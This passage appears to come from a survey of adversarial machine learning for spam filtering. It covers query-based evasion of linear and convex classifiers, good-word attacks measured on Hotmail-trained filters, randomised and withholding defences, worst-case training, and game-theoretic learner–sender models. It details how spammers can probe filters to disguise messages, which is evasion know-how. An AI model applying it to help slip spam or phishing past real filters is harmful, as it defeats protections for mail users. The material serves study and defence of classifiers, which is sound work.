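| drop "meeting" | free, offer, thesis | 1.0 | flagged |
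| drop "thesis" | free, offer, meeting | 1.8 | flagged |
| replace both with "regards" | free, offer, regards | 2.2 | flagged |
| replace both by deleting "free" | offer | 1.0 | flagged |
| replace both by deleting "offer" | free | 1.5 | flagged |

The attacker sees only the filter's decisions. After seven tests, the attacker has reduced the four differences to two, and the result is the same disguise that Dalvi and colleagues' spammer would calculate from the filter's weights.

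The order of the tests affects the outcome. If the attacker had first dropped "thesis" and then "meeting", both steps would have succeeded and the procedure would have ended with an empty message. The empty message also differs from the ideal in two words, so it counts as equally good under equal costs, even though it contains no sales pitch. A realistic cost function would assign a higher cost to deleting the sales words, but the guarantee for yes-or-no features holds only when costs are equal.

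None of the replacements worked in this example, but they sometimes do. Suppose the ideal message is just "free", which scores 1.5. Adding "meeting" and "regards" lowers the score to −0.5, and the message needs both words to pass. Adding "thesis" instead gives the same score with one word rather than two.

The procedure may not find the evasion with the fewest changes, but it never ends with more than twice that number. Suppose the smallest evasion uses m changes and the procedure has stopped with more than 2m, none of them in common. Let R be the amount by which the ideal message's score has to fall. Together the m changes lower the score by at least R, so the best of them lowers it by at least R/m. If any one of the procedure's changes is set aside, the others lower the score by less than R, since otherwise the procedure would have undone that change. There are at least 2m of these others,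 enough for m pairs, so the weakest pair lowers the score by less than R/m. Replacing that pair with the best of the m changes would lower the score further and use one fewer change, so the procedure could not have stopped there. If the two solutions share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

### Tests on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Each filter had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also produces a linear classifier but chooses the weights to predict the labels directly. Both filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail, which Lowd and Meek attribute partly to inconsistent labelling.

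The simulated attacker didn't know the filters' features and worked from one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran a more efficient version of the swap procedure 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each run with one spam message and one legitimate message.

| Word list and filter | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
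|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

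The median number of changes was within 17% of the minimum in every case, and the worst was 50% above it, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. The minimum seems to be the fewest changes possible with the same word list, since the shorter lists required more changes without raising the ratios to the minimum. Against naive Bayes, using the common words instead of the dictionary added 11 changes to the median but cut the number of queries by about 90%.

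These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the attacker never found two messages that differed in one word and got different decisions. The attacker could change only words in the body, and other features sometimes determined the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could avoid this failure by changing the subject line or starting with different messages.

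### Lists of good words

The swap procedure disguises only one message. A spammer with many messages would rather have a list of words that helps any of them get past the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how easily a spammer could get such a list, again using filters trained on Hotmail messages.

The attack starts with a message that the filter only just flags. The spammer adds one dictionary word at a time, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. In the example filter, "regards" gets the message "free, meeting" through. A longer version of the attack also finds the best words, by adding a suspicious word along with each good one. With "offer" added, "thesis" still gets the message through with a score of −0.2, but "regards" leaves the score at 1.0, so "thesis" is the stronger word.

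The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, the average number of queries needed to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| best list made without queries | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| first good words found | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| best good words found | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

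Without queries, the spammer has to guess. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but it took at least 845 of them. The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. The numbers in the first row somewhat understate the attacker's difficulty, because they assume the best source of words for each filter. News articles supplied the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, while old discussion-group messages did the reverse. A spammer who chose the wrong source would need 257 words against naive Bayes or 735 against maximum entropy, and couldn't tell without feedback which source was better.

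The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but it was easier to evade with queries because it gave some words very large weights. When it was trained to use smaller weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

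Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining to be the only effective defence. Before retraining, adding the best words to spam cut the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 87%, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on spam with added words, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the test seems to have reused the old word lists, so it doesn't measure how well the retrained filters would do against a spammer who queried them again. Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that learners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

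### Filters with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear filters to any classifier whose flagged region or passed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear classifier. A detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour has a convex passed region. The theory assumes continuous features.

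Reconstructing a convex region can take exponentially many queries, but evasion may take far fewer. Suppose the flagged region is convex and a message's distance from the attacker's ideal message is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The points within distance C form a diamond around the ideal message. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, and each corner changes only one feature. If the filter flags every corner, it also flags everything inside the diamond, because the flagged region is convex, so any evasion must lie farther away than C. If it passes a corner, the attacker has an evasion at distance C. Either result narrows the range in which the minimum distance for evasion can lie. With 1,000 features and a minimum somewhere between 1 and 1,000, seven rounds of at most 2,000 queries each bring the attacker within 10% of it.

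This test fails if only the passed region is convex, because that region can cut through a side of the diamond without reaching a corner. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks inside the passed region, repeatedly cutting away the part that can't contain a point closer to the diamond's center. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but comes to about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features, far too many for a real attack.

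Other cost functions can be harder still:

| Cost of a change | Flagged region convex | Passed region convex |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum of changes | roughly proportional to D | polynomial, about D⁵ |
| straight-line distance | exponential | polynomial |
| largest single change | exponential, to get closer than a factor of 2 | polynomial |

With straight-line distance, the points within distance C of the attacker's starting point form a ball, which has no corners. The ball bulges out between any small set of tested points, and an unflagged point may lie in one of the bulges. For 100 features, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound works out to more than 10³⁷ queries to find an evasion within 10% of the minimum distance, and over a million to find one within a factor of 2. These figures are for the worst case among all convex flagged regions. A linear filter is much easier to evade, because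 the attacker can estimate its weights and calculate the shortest way across the boundary.

For spam, the natural way to measure an attacker's changes is to add them up, so the results mostly favour the attacker. Distance is a more common measure for neural networks, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses it with an attacker who sees only the predicted label. But neural networks needn't have convex regions, so these bounds don't carry over to them directly.

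The attacker modelled by Nelson and colleagues can test any combination of feature values against a filter that never changes. A real spammer has to write an email with those features, may not see every decision clearly, and may face a filter that retrains during the attack. These obstacles don't make deployed filters safe. Liang, Su and colleagues found in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) that phishing pages could evade a widely used commercial filter.

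### Choosing a filter at random

A learner could try to confuse attackers by making the filter give some wrong answers on purpose. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would help much, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the deliberate errors cause the filter to misclassify more mail.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a learner that trains two filters and picks one at random for each message. They used randomness because of a theorem that if a type of classifier can be learned efficiently, an attacker can efficiently copy a single filter of that type by running the same kind of learning algorithm on its decisions.

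They describe the theorem as a significant generalisation of the ACRE results, but their attacker has a different goal, which is to build a copy of the filter that agrees with it on nearly all ordinary inputs. The filter that passes only two messages is easy to copy in this sense, yet finding which of the two suits the attacker better can take an exponentially long search.

If the learner picks randomly between two filters, the attacker's copy can't match both. Suppose the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages and the learner uses the first with probability p. The best single copy is then wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of messages, which is largest when p is one half.

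How often the learner should use each filter depends on the kind of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds a message that gets past one filter. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, that message also gets past the other filter with probability 1 − Δ. The learner should use each filter half the time, even if one is more accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of messages, the learner usually does best to always use the more accurate filter.

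Switching randomly between two filters helps the defender little when both are accurate. If each misclassifies 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. An attacker who can find a message that passes both filters always succeeds. Vorobeychik and Li saw a similar pattern when they tried to copy filters trained on Enron emails. Switching between two filters that used different features made the copies less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the filters got more training data and became more alike.

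The 98% figure is based on the assumption that the filters disagree about disguised spam no more often than about ordinary mail. Filters that rely on different words might do better. If one counts "thesis" as a sign of legitimate mail and the other counts "regards", they could classify almost all ordinary mail the same way, but a message padded with "thesis" would pass only one of them. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) similarly finds that, for applicants, randomising is most likely to help when several nearly optimal classifiers rely on different features. Its experiments cover only decision trees on three datasets.

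Randomness in training can also make a filter harder to copy, even if the learner uses the same trained filter for every message. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, and this bound rises as the boundary produced by training becomes less predictable. The bound applies to attackers who know neither the training data nor the random choices made in training.

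### Withholding some decisions

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer reveals. A learner might therefore slow attackers down by withholding some decisions, for instance by sending doubtful cases to manual review, although a withheld decision can also give the attacker information.

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the example of a fraud filter that accepts a transaction if its risk score is below a secret threshold. The filter may withhold 30% of its decisions. If it withholds those closest to the threshold, an attacker who knows the threshold can't get a transaction accepted just below it. But an attacker who doesn't know the threshold can tell from each withheld decision that it is near. If the filter withholds decisions at random,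 an attacker learns nothing about the threshold from them, but 70% of the transactions just below it get through.

In the worst case, the number of queries needed to copy a classifier to within error ε grows as 1/ε if the learner withholds decisions at random, but only as log(1/ε) if it withholds those near the boundary. Gaikwad notes that the fraud filter doesn't show this gap, because an attacker who chooses which scores to test can find the threshold by repeated halving under either rule. The proof of the 1/ε rate also assumes that the attacker tests the most informative inputs only about as often as they occur in ordinary traffic. An attacker who makes up inputs may not be limited in this way, an advantage that *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* describes.

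The faster rate also requires the band of withheld decisions to be narrow compared with the precision the attacker wants. With a wider band, the attacker may learn only that the boundary is somewhere inside it, unless the band has a sharp edge at a known distance from the boundary.

Gaikwad measured a related leak, in which the classifier returns its decision along with the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. Across seven classification tasks, this extra information let an attacker copy the classifier with up to 200 times fewer queries than an established method that uses only the decisions.

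## Training against the worst possible change

A learner who can't estimate spammers' gains and costs can still decide which changes to guard against. The learner fixes a set of allowed changes, assumes that each training example will undergo the most harmful one, and picks the classifier with the lowest loss under that assumption. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, developed this method for an attacker who can delete features, such as words in a message.

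They also had in mind features that disappear without an attacker. A word like "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam one month and absent the next, and individual pixels in a camera can fail. A classifier that relies heavily on one feature does badly once that feature disappears.

### The worst deletions

Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, so that y × score is positive whenever the filter is right. The hinge loss of a message is:

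loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. A misclassified message has a loss of at least 1, so the total loss is at least the number of errors. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to minimise this loss plus a penalty on large weights.

Now suppose an attacker can set up to K features of each message to zero. In a linear classifier, deleting a feature removes its contribution to the score and affects nothing else. The worst deletions are therefore the K features that contribute most to the correct decision:

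worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

s = the sum of the K largest values of y × wᵢ × xᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Sorting is enough to find the worst deletions, because each deletion counts equally toward the limit of K. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer had to solve a knapsack problem because changes had different costs.

In the example filter, the "free offer" message scores 3.0. If K = 1, the worst deletion is "free", which leaves a score of 1.0. The filter still flags the message, and the hinge loss is still zero. If K = 2, the attacker deletes "offer" as well. The score drops to −0.5, the message passes, and the loss is 1.5.

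The same rule applies to legitimate mail. The colleague's message about being free for a meeting scores 0.3, and "meeting" is the only word that lowers its score. Deleting that word raises the score to 1.5 and the loss from 1.3 to 2.5. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that legitimate mail never changes in response to the filter, but this imaginary attacker also alters legitimate mail to get it blocked.

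### How the problem stays convex

For any fixed set of deletions, the hinge loss is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. The maximum of several convex functions is convex too, so the worst-case loss is also convex. Training is difficult because there are so many possible deletions, with about 43 billion ways to delete ten words out of 57.

Globerson and Roweis avoid listing them. They first let the attacker delete features partially, as long as the fractions add up to K. This gives the attacker no advantage, because part of a small contribution is never worth more than the same part of a large one. They then replace the attacker's maximisation with its dual, a minimisation that has the same answer:

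s = the minimum over z of K × z + the sum over i of max(0, y × wᵢ × xᵢ − z)

The number z works as a cut-off. For the "free offer" message, the contributions are 2.0 and 1.5. With K = 1, a cut-off of 1.5 gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, which is the largest contribution. With K = 2, the same cut-off gives 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is the sum of both. The learner can now minimise over the weights and the cut-offs at once by solving a convex quadratic program, which standard software can do.

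The program needs roughly one extra variable for every feature of every message, so it was practical for about 1,000 messages with 1,000 features. Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors later described a faster method in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). The method finds each message's worst deletions at the current weights and then adjusts the weights, and repeating these steps a few hundred times was enough.

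An attacker who must delete the same K words from every message is weaker but harder to train against. The problem is still convex, but sorting no longer finds the worst words, because deleting a word may hurt the classification of one message and help that of another. Globerson and Roweis could solve this version only by trying every set of K words, which was often impossible because K needed to be around ten or more.

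### Why training spreads the weight

The learner in effect trains on each message with its K most useful words missing. Giving "free" a larger weight doesn't help the learner catch spam from which the attacker would delete "free" anyway, but it does make errors more likely on legitimate messages that contain the word, and it increases the penalty on large weights. The learner gains more by raising the weights of other words in the same spam.

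Suppose a spam message contains "free", "offer" and three other words that are just as typical of spam but have no weight in the example filter. It scores 3.0, and deleting "free" and "offer" gets it through. If the learner spreads the same total weight evenly over the five words, each gets 0.7. The message still scores 3.0, but deleting any two words leaves 1.6. Even with only one of the words left, the message scores 0.2 and is flagged. No choice of word weights can protect the two-word "free offer" message, because two deletions leave only the constant.

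Training also spreads weight across innocent words, because the imaginary attacker deletes words from legitimate mail too. If the −2.0 on "thesis" were split among four words at −0.5 each, a spammer would have to add all four to get the same effect. Training against deletions should therefore give some protection against added words, even though the imaginary attacker isn't allowed to add any. This fits Rota Bulò and colleagues' finding that the filters with the most even weights coped best with unexpected attacks.

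An ordinary penalty on large weights also evens them out, but it doesn't account for which messages depend on only a few features. Globerson and Roweis compared the two approaches on artificial data with 20 features. The rule that generated the labels gave one feature a weight of 5 and the others a weight of −2. As they deleted the strong feature from more of the test examples, the SVM's error rate rose, while that of a classifier trained with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

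### Tests on digits and spam

The digit experiments used pairs of handwritten digits that are hard for an SVM to tell apart, such as 4 and 9. Globerson and Roweis trained on 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. They repeated this with 20 random samples. The classifier trained against deletions lost less accuracy than the SVM as they deleted more pixels.

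For 4 and 7 with 50 pixels deleted, accuracy improved as K rose to about 25. The best K was well below 50 because the experimenters deleted pixels at random, and 50 random deletions do less damage than the 50 worst ones, which could make a five look like a three. The comparison also helped the learner somewhat, because the images used to choose K had as many pixels deleted as the test images. A learner facing a new attack wouldn't have such images.

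For spam, they used a public collection of 4,601 messages with 57 features and trained on only 50 of them. Training against deletions beat the SVM even when they deleted nothing from the test messages. They suggest that the SVM had overfitted its small training set or that the mail had changed over time. On 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox, with 185 word features, the new method beat the SVM until about 20 words were missing. Beyond that, neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class.

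A larger test used 4,000 training messages from one inbox and 7,500 test messages from three others, with 206,908 word features. The *Dataset Shift* chapter and *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, both report results for it. Teo and colleagues also tried a broader set of changes, in which an attacker can rescale word counts as well as delete words. The messages were prepared differently in the two studies, so figures are comparable only within a row.

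| Accuracy on mail from other inboxes | Ordinary SVM | Trained against deletion | Trained against rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dataset Shift* chapter | 77.20% | 86.63% | not tested |
| Teo and colleagues | 74.75% | 81.73% | 83.71% |

A gain of 7 to 9 percentage points is large, and both deletion results used K = 14. But nobody altered the test messages, so the gain comes from coping better with other people's mail, which is useful but different from resisting a spammer. The digit experiments deleted pixels at random, and only the artificial data had its most important feature removed on purpose. The evidence that the method works against deliberate deletion is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it copes with ordinary change.

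### Other sets of allowed changes

Deletion is only one possible change. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) studied interval data, where the learner knows only a range for each measurement. As Brückner and Scheffer (2011) describe it in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, each training example becomes a box, and the learner minimises the loss at the worst point in it. For a linear classifier, that point is a corner of the box. If every feature can move by up to r, the attacker moves each one by r in the harmful direction, which changes the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights.

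The minimax probability machine allows changes to the distribution of the data instead of to single examples. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assume that the learner knows the mean and covariance of each class, meaning the average of each feature and how the features vary together. Any distribution with those values is allowed. If a class's average score is d standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, then the worst possible error rate for that class is:

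worst error rate = 1 / (1 + d²)

The learner chooses the weights and threshold to make d as large as possible for both classes. A d of 3 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the actual rate would be about 0.1%.

The guarantees were loose in practice too. In the conference version, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' *Minimax Probability Machine*, the linear classifier for breast cancer data was guaranteed 84.4% accuracy and reached 97.2% on test data. For diabetes data, the figures were 31.2% and 73.8%. This pessimism doesn't necessarily make the classifier worse. If both classes are normally distributed, the method gives the same boundary and only the predicted accuracy is higher.

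This guarantee offers little protection against evasion. A spammer who adds "thesis" to every message changes the mean of that feature in spam, and the guarantee covers only distributions that keep the original mean.

Teo and colleagues allow any change that leaves the true class the same, provided the learner has a way to find the worst one. These changes might be small shifts and rotations of an image, or substitutions like "V1agra" for "Viagra" in spam. They have to stay small, since enough edits turn "Viagra" into "diagram", and a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. The learner can also give less weight to errors on extreme changes, such as darkening an image until no one can read it.

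In their spam test, the attacker could multiply the counts of up to ten words by any factor from 0.5 to 8. Sorting again finds the worst choice. The attacker either reduces the counts of the words that help the correct decision most or increases the counts of those that hurt it most.

Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, in *A Unified Robust Classification Model*, treat SVMs and the minimax probability machine as forms of one robust optimisation problem. More recent work often limits the total movement of the data. Chen and Xie (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a fixed distance of the training data. That distance is the smallest average amount examples must move to turn one distribution into the other, with a label change counted as a move of fixed length. Adversarial training of neural networks also minimises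 a worst-case loss, but it limits the movement of each input separately.

### When a penalty on weights is enough

The difference between a total limit and a limit for each example is central to a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. Regularisation means adding a penalty on large weights during training. They prove that a regularised SVM already solves a worst-case problem. Suppose an attacker can move the training examples by any amounts whose lengths add up to at most c. Then for every choice of weights:

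the largest possible total hinge loss = c × ‖w‖ + the total hinge loss on the unmoved examples

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The robust problem minimises the left side, and ordinary regularised training minimises the right side. SVMs usually penalise ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, which gives the same classifiers if the learner adjusts the size of the penalty.

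The proof works because the attacker can do no better than use the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. Moving that example in the worst direction raises its loss by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, or c × ‖w‖ in total. Spreading the budget over several examples never adds more than that.

The theorem has three conditions:

- No linear classifier gets every training example right. Otherwise there might be no misclassified example to move, and part of the budget could be wasted on examples whose loss is still zero.
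- All the training examples share one budget.
- The allowed moves are symmetric, so that moving an example in one direction is as easy as moving it in the opposite direction. Deletion doesn't satisfy this, because an attacker who can only remove words can't add them.

Other ways of measuring distance give other penalties. If the length of a move is the largest change to any one feature, the penalty is c times the sum of the absolute weights.

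The shared budget makes this a weak promise about spammers. The example filter's weight vector has a length of about 3.5, so a budget of 1 adds at most 3.5 to the total loss, whether there are 100 training messages or 100,000. A spammer can disguise every message in a campaign, and each disguise uses up none of the effort available for the next. If every message can move by a distance r, the loss of each one becomes:

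max(0, 1 − y × score + r × ‖w‖)

With 100,000 messages and r = 1, the total could rise by up to 350,000.

Xu and colleagues consider limits of this second kind too conservative, because they let all the data shift in the worst direction at once. That objection is good if the changes come from random noise, but much weaker for spam, where thousands of messages may gain the same innocent words in the same week. The theorem helps explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data, since test examples are often like training examples that have moved slightly, but it doesn't show that a regularised filter can resist evasion. The SVMs that did worse than deletion training were already regularised, and so were the maximum entropy filters that Lowd and Meek evaded after training them to use smaller weights.

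### A limit in place of a cost

Training against the worst change avoids one of the main weaknesses of Dalvi and colleagues' second filter, which passes undisguised spam if the learner overestimates what a delivered message is worth to the spammer. In worst-case training, leaving a message unchanged is always allowed, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the original message. A wrong estimate of the spammer's profit therefore doesn't create this weakness.

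But a fixed limit is itself a crude cost function, which assigns zero cost to every change within the limit and infinite cost to any change beyond it. With K = 2, the attacker can delete both sales words from "free offer", even though the message then no longer advertises anything. The attacker cannot delete a second word when K = 1, even if the message would work almost as well without it.

Neither limit covers adding "thesis" and "meeting", the disguise that got the same message past the filter earlier. Rescaling doesn't cover it either, because a word that isn't in the message has a count of zero, and zero times 8 is still zero. Teo and colleagues offer rescaling partly as a way to handle inserted common words, but it covers only extra copies of words already in the message.

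The learner also has to choose K. The *Dataset Shift* chapter does this by testing different values on separate data, and concedes that the imaginary attacker may be "too strong" when little deletion takes place. In that case, the test should select K = 0, which is the ordinary SVM. But past mail shows only how much spam has changed so far, not how many words spammers will delete once they face the new filter. The learner still has to predict that number, even though it no longer needs to estimate the spammer's payoff.

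Brückner and Scheffer object that worst-case training often makes "overly pessimistic assumptions about the adversary's behavior". A fraudster wants to make money, which isn't the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail. In the example of the colleague's message, the learner gives up some accuracy to guard against an attacker who would delete "meeting" just to get the message blocked, but no spammer gains from that.

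The *Dataset Shift* chapter accepts that real spammers may know less about the filter than the imaginary attacker does. It argues that a classifier prepared for the worst case is also prepared for any other strategy. This holds for changes within the limit. If the worst deletion of K words can't get a training message past the filter, no other deletion of K words can, whatever the sender's motive. A guarantee based on the spammer's profit would fail if the learner's estimate of that profit were wrong.

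Brückner and Scheffer's experiments give some idea of how much the pessimism hurts performance. They trained filters on small samples of old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail, making 80 comparisons between each pair of methods. Teo and colleagues' method did significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 64 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Brückner and Scheffer also tested three versions of their own game, in which the learner moves first. One version assumes a worst-case sender. The other two assume a sender who only wants messages delivered, but use different formulas for the sender's loss. The worst-case version won 17 comparisons and lost 46 against one of these, and won nine and lost 48 against the other. All three versions used the same loss for the learner, so the difference comes from what they assume about the sender. However, the spammers who wrote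 the test messages were trying to get past the filters of their day and had never seen the ones in the experiment.

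## Games between a learner and a sender with different aims

Brückner and Scheffer model the sender as a player who wants mail delivered, rather than as a worst-case attacker. The sender represents everyone who writes to the filter's users, both spammers and honest people. The learner and the sender have opposite interests over spam, but both want legitimate mail to get through.

The sender's reaction depends on what the sender can see. Brückner and Scheffer published a game in 2009, revised with Christian Kanzow in 2012, in which both sides choose at the same time. In their 2011 game, the learner chooses first and the sender responds to the finished filter.

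### What each side minimises

Nobody has future mail to train on, so both games use altered copies of past messages in its place. The sender turns each training message x into a new version x′, and the learner chooses the filter's weights w. The new version's score is w · x′, and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, as before. If every message counts equally, the two sides minimise:

learner's cost = average of L(w · x′, y) + (ρ_L / 2) × ‖w‖²

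sender's cost = average of S(w · x′) + (ρ_S / 2) × average of ‖x′ − x‖²

L is the learner's loss, which is large when the score is on the wrong side of the threshold. S is the sender's loss, which rises with the score because high-scoring messages don't arrive. ρ_L sets the penalty on large weights, and ρ_S sets the penalty on changing a message, measured by the squared distance between the old and new versions. The full model also lets each side count some messages more heavily than others, so a provider can treat a lost business letter as worse than a missed spam message.

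A common choice is the logistic loss:

L = ln(1 + e^(−y × score)) and S = ln(1 + e^score)

For legitimate mail, y is −1 and the two formulas are identical. The worst-case attacker would delete "meeting" from the colleague's message, but this sender would rather add an innocent word to it, which also helps the learner.

### Choosing at the same time

When neither side sees the other's choice, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation never settled, partly because they could only add a word or leave it out. Here both sides can make small adjustments. The learner can give the word "thesis" a little less weight, and the sender can add a little less of it, until neither would gain from another change.

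Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex, both penalties are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a bounded, convex set. If there are several equilibria, and the learner and sender each play their part of a different one, both can end up with arbitrarily high costs, just as two drivers who meet on a narrow road crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

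Three further conditions together guarantee that there is only one equilibrium:

- The two losses have the same curvature at every score. The logistic pair above satisfies this.
- The penalties are large enough. For logistic losses and equally weighted messages, ρ_L × ρ_S ≥ 1 is sufficient. If changing mail is cheap for the sender, the learner has to keep the weights small.
- The cost of changing one message doesn't depend on how the sender changes the others, or else both sides weight each message equally. Squared distance meets the first alternative.

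The 2009 paper had claimed a uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The proof showed that two matrices each had a certain property and assumed that their sum did too, which isn't true in general. The 2012 conditions replace that theorem.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from many random starting points on a provider's mail. The runs always reached the same filter when the condition on the penalties held, and still did when ρ_L was as low as a quarter of the value the condition requires. With much smaller values, some runs didn't converge or moved towards different equilibria.

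The theory gives two practical filters, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine. Nash logistic regression uses the logistic losses. The hinge loss has a corner, so it isn't smooth enough for the Nash support vector machine. Brückner and colleagues replace the corner with a piece of a cosine curve.

They tested both on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each: an email provider's mail from 2007 to 2010, mailing lists with added spam from 1999 to 2006, some of the researchers' own mail, and the TREC 2007 collection, assembled for a spam-filtering competition. In one experiment they simulated a sender who either left messages alone or made the equilibrium changes. The table gives the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that the filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam, and is 1 for a perfect filter.

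| Collection | Ordinary logistic regression, mail unchanged | Nash version, mail unchanged | Ordinary logistic regression, mail changed | Nash version, mail changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash version lost 0.033 when the sender left the mail unchanged and gained 0.013 when the sender changed it, so it would do better on average only if the chance of a change were above about 72%. On the mailing lists, a chance of 14% would be enough. The simulated sender had exactly the costs that the learner assumed, an advantage that Dalvi and colleagues' filter also had in its tests.

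Brückner and colleagues ran a less artificial test on real mail that arrived after the training messages. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection, repeated this 20 times with different samples, and divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks. Four collections gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in eight. The Nash support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 and significantly worse in two. Both Nash methods also beat worst-case training against deletions, logistic regression by 57 to five and the support vector machine by 57 to three.

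Achieving these gains took up to 150 times as much computing time as the ordinary method. The gains also depended on the value of ρ_S, which the researchers couldn't learn from the data. Changing ρ_S made almost no difference to accuracy on the newest training mail but a noticeable difference on the test mail, so they fixed it at a value that worked reasonably well for many settings of ρ_L. Worst-case training has the same problem with K, the number of deletions.

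### Responding to a finished filter

A spammer who can test messages against a filter doesn't have to guess what the learner chose. The 2011 game makes the strongest assumption of this kind: the sender sees the weights and then picks the cheapest response. The learner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

choose w to minimise the learner's cost, given that
the new messages x′ minimise the sender's cost for that w

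If the sender has several equally good responses, the learner prepares for the one that is worst for the learner. Two-level problems like this are NP-hard even if every formula in them is linear.

Squared distance makes the inner problem much easier. The sender's loss depends only on the score, so a change that leaves the score alone costs something and achieves nothing. The cheapest way to lower the score is to move the message straight against the weight vector. To find how far, set the derivative of the sender's cost for one message to zero:

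S′(w · x′) × w + ρ_S × (x′ − x) = 0

which gives

x′ = x − (S′(w · x′) / ρ_S) × w

S′ is the rate at which the sender's loss rises with the score. If S is convex, only one x′ satisfies this equation, so there are no ties. The learner can replace the inner problem with the equation and solve a single combined optimisation problem. This problem isn't convex, so standard software may find only a local optimum.

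The simplest case is a linear loss, S = score, for which S′ is always 1. In the example filter with ρ_S = 10, the sender subtracts a tenth of each word's weight from that word's value in the message. In the "free offer" message, "free" drops from 1 to 0.8 and "offer" from 1 to 0.85, while "thesis" rises from 0 to 0.2, "meeting" to 0.12 and "regards" to 0.08. The score falls from 3.0 to about 1.8.

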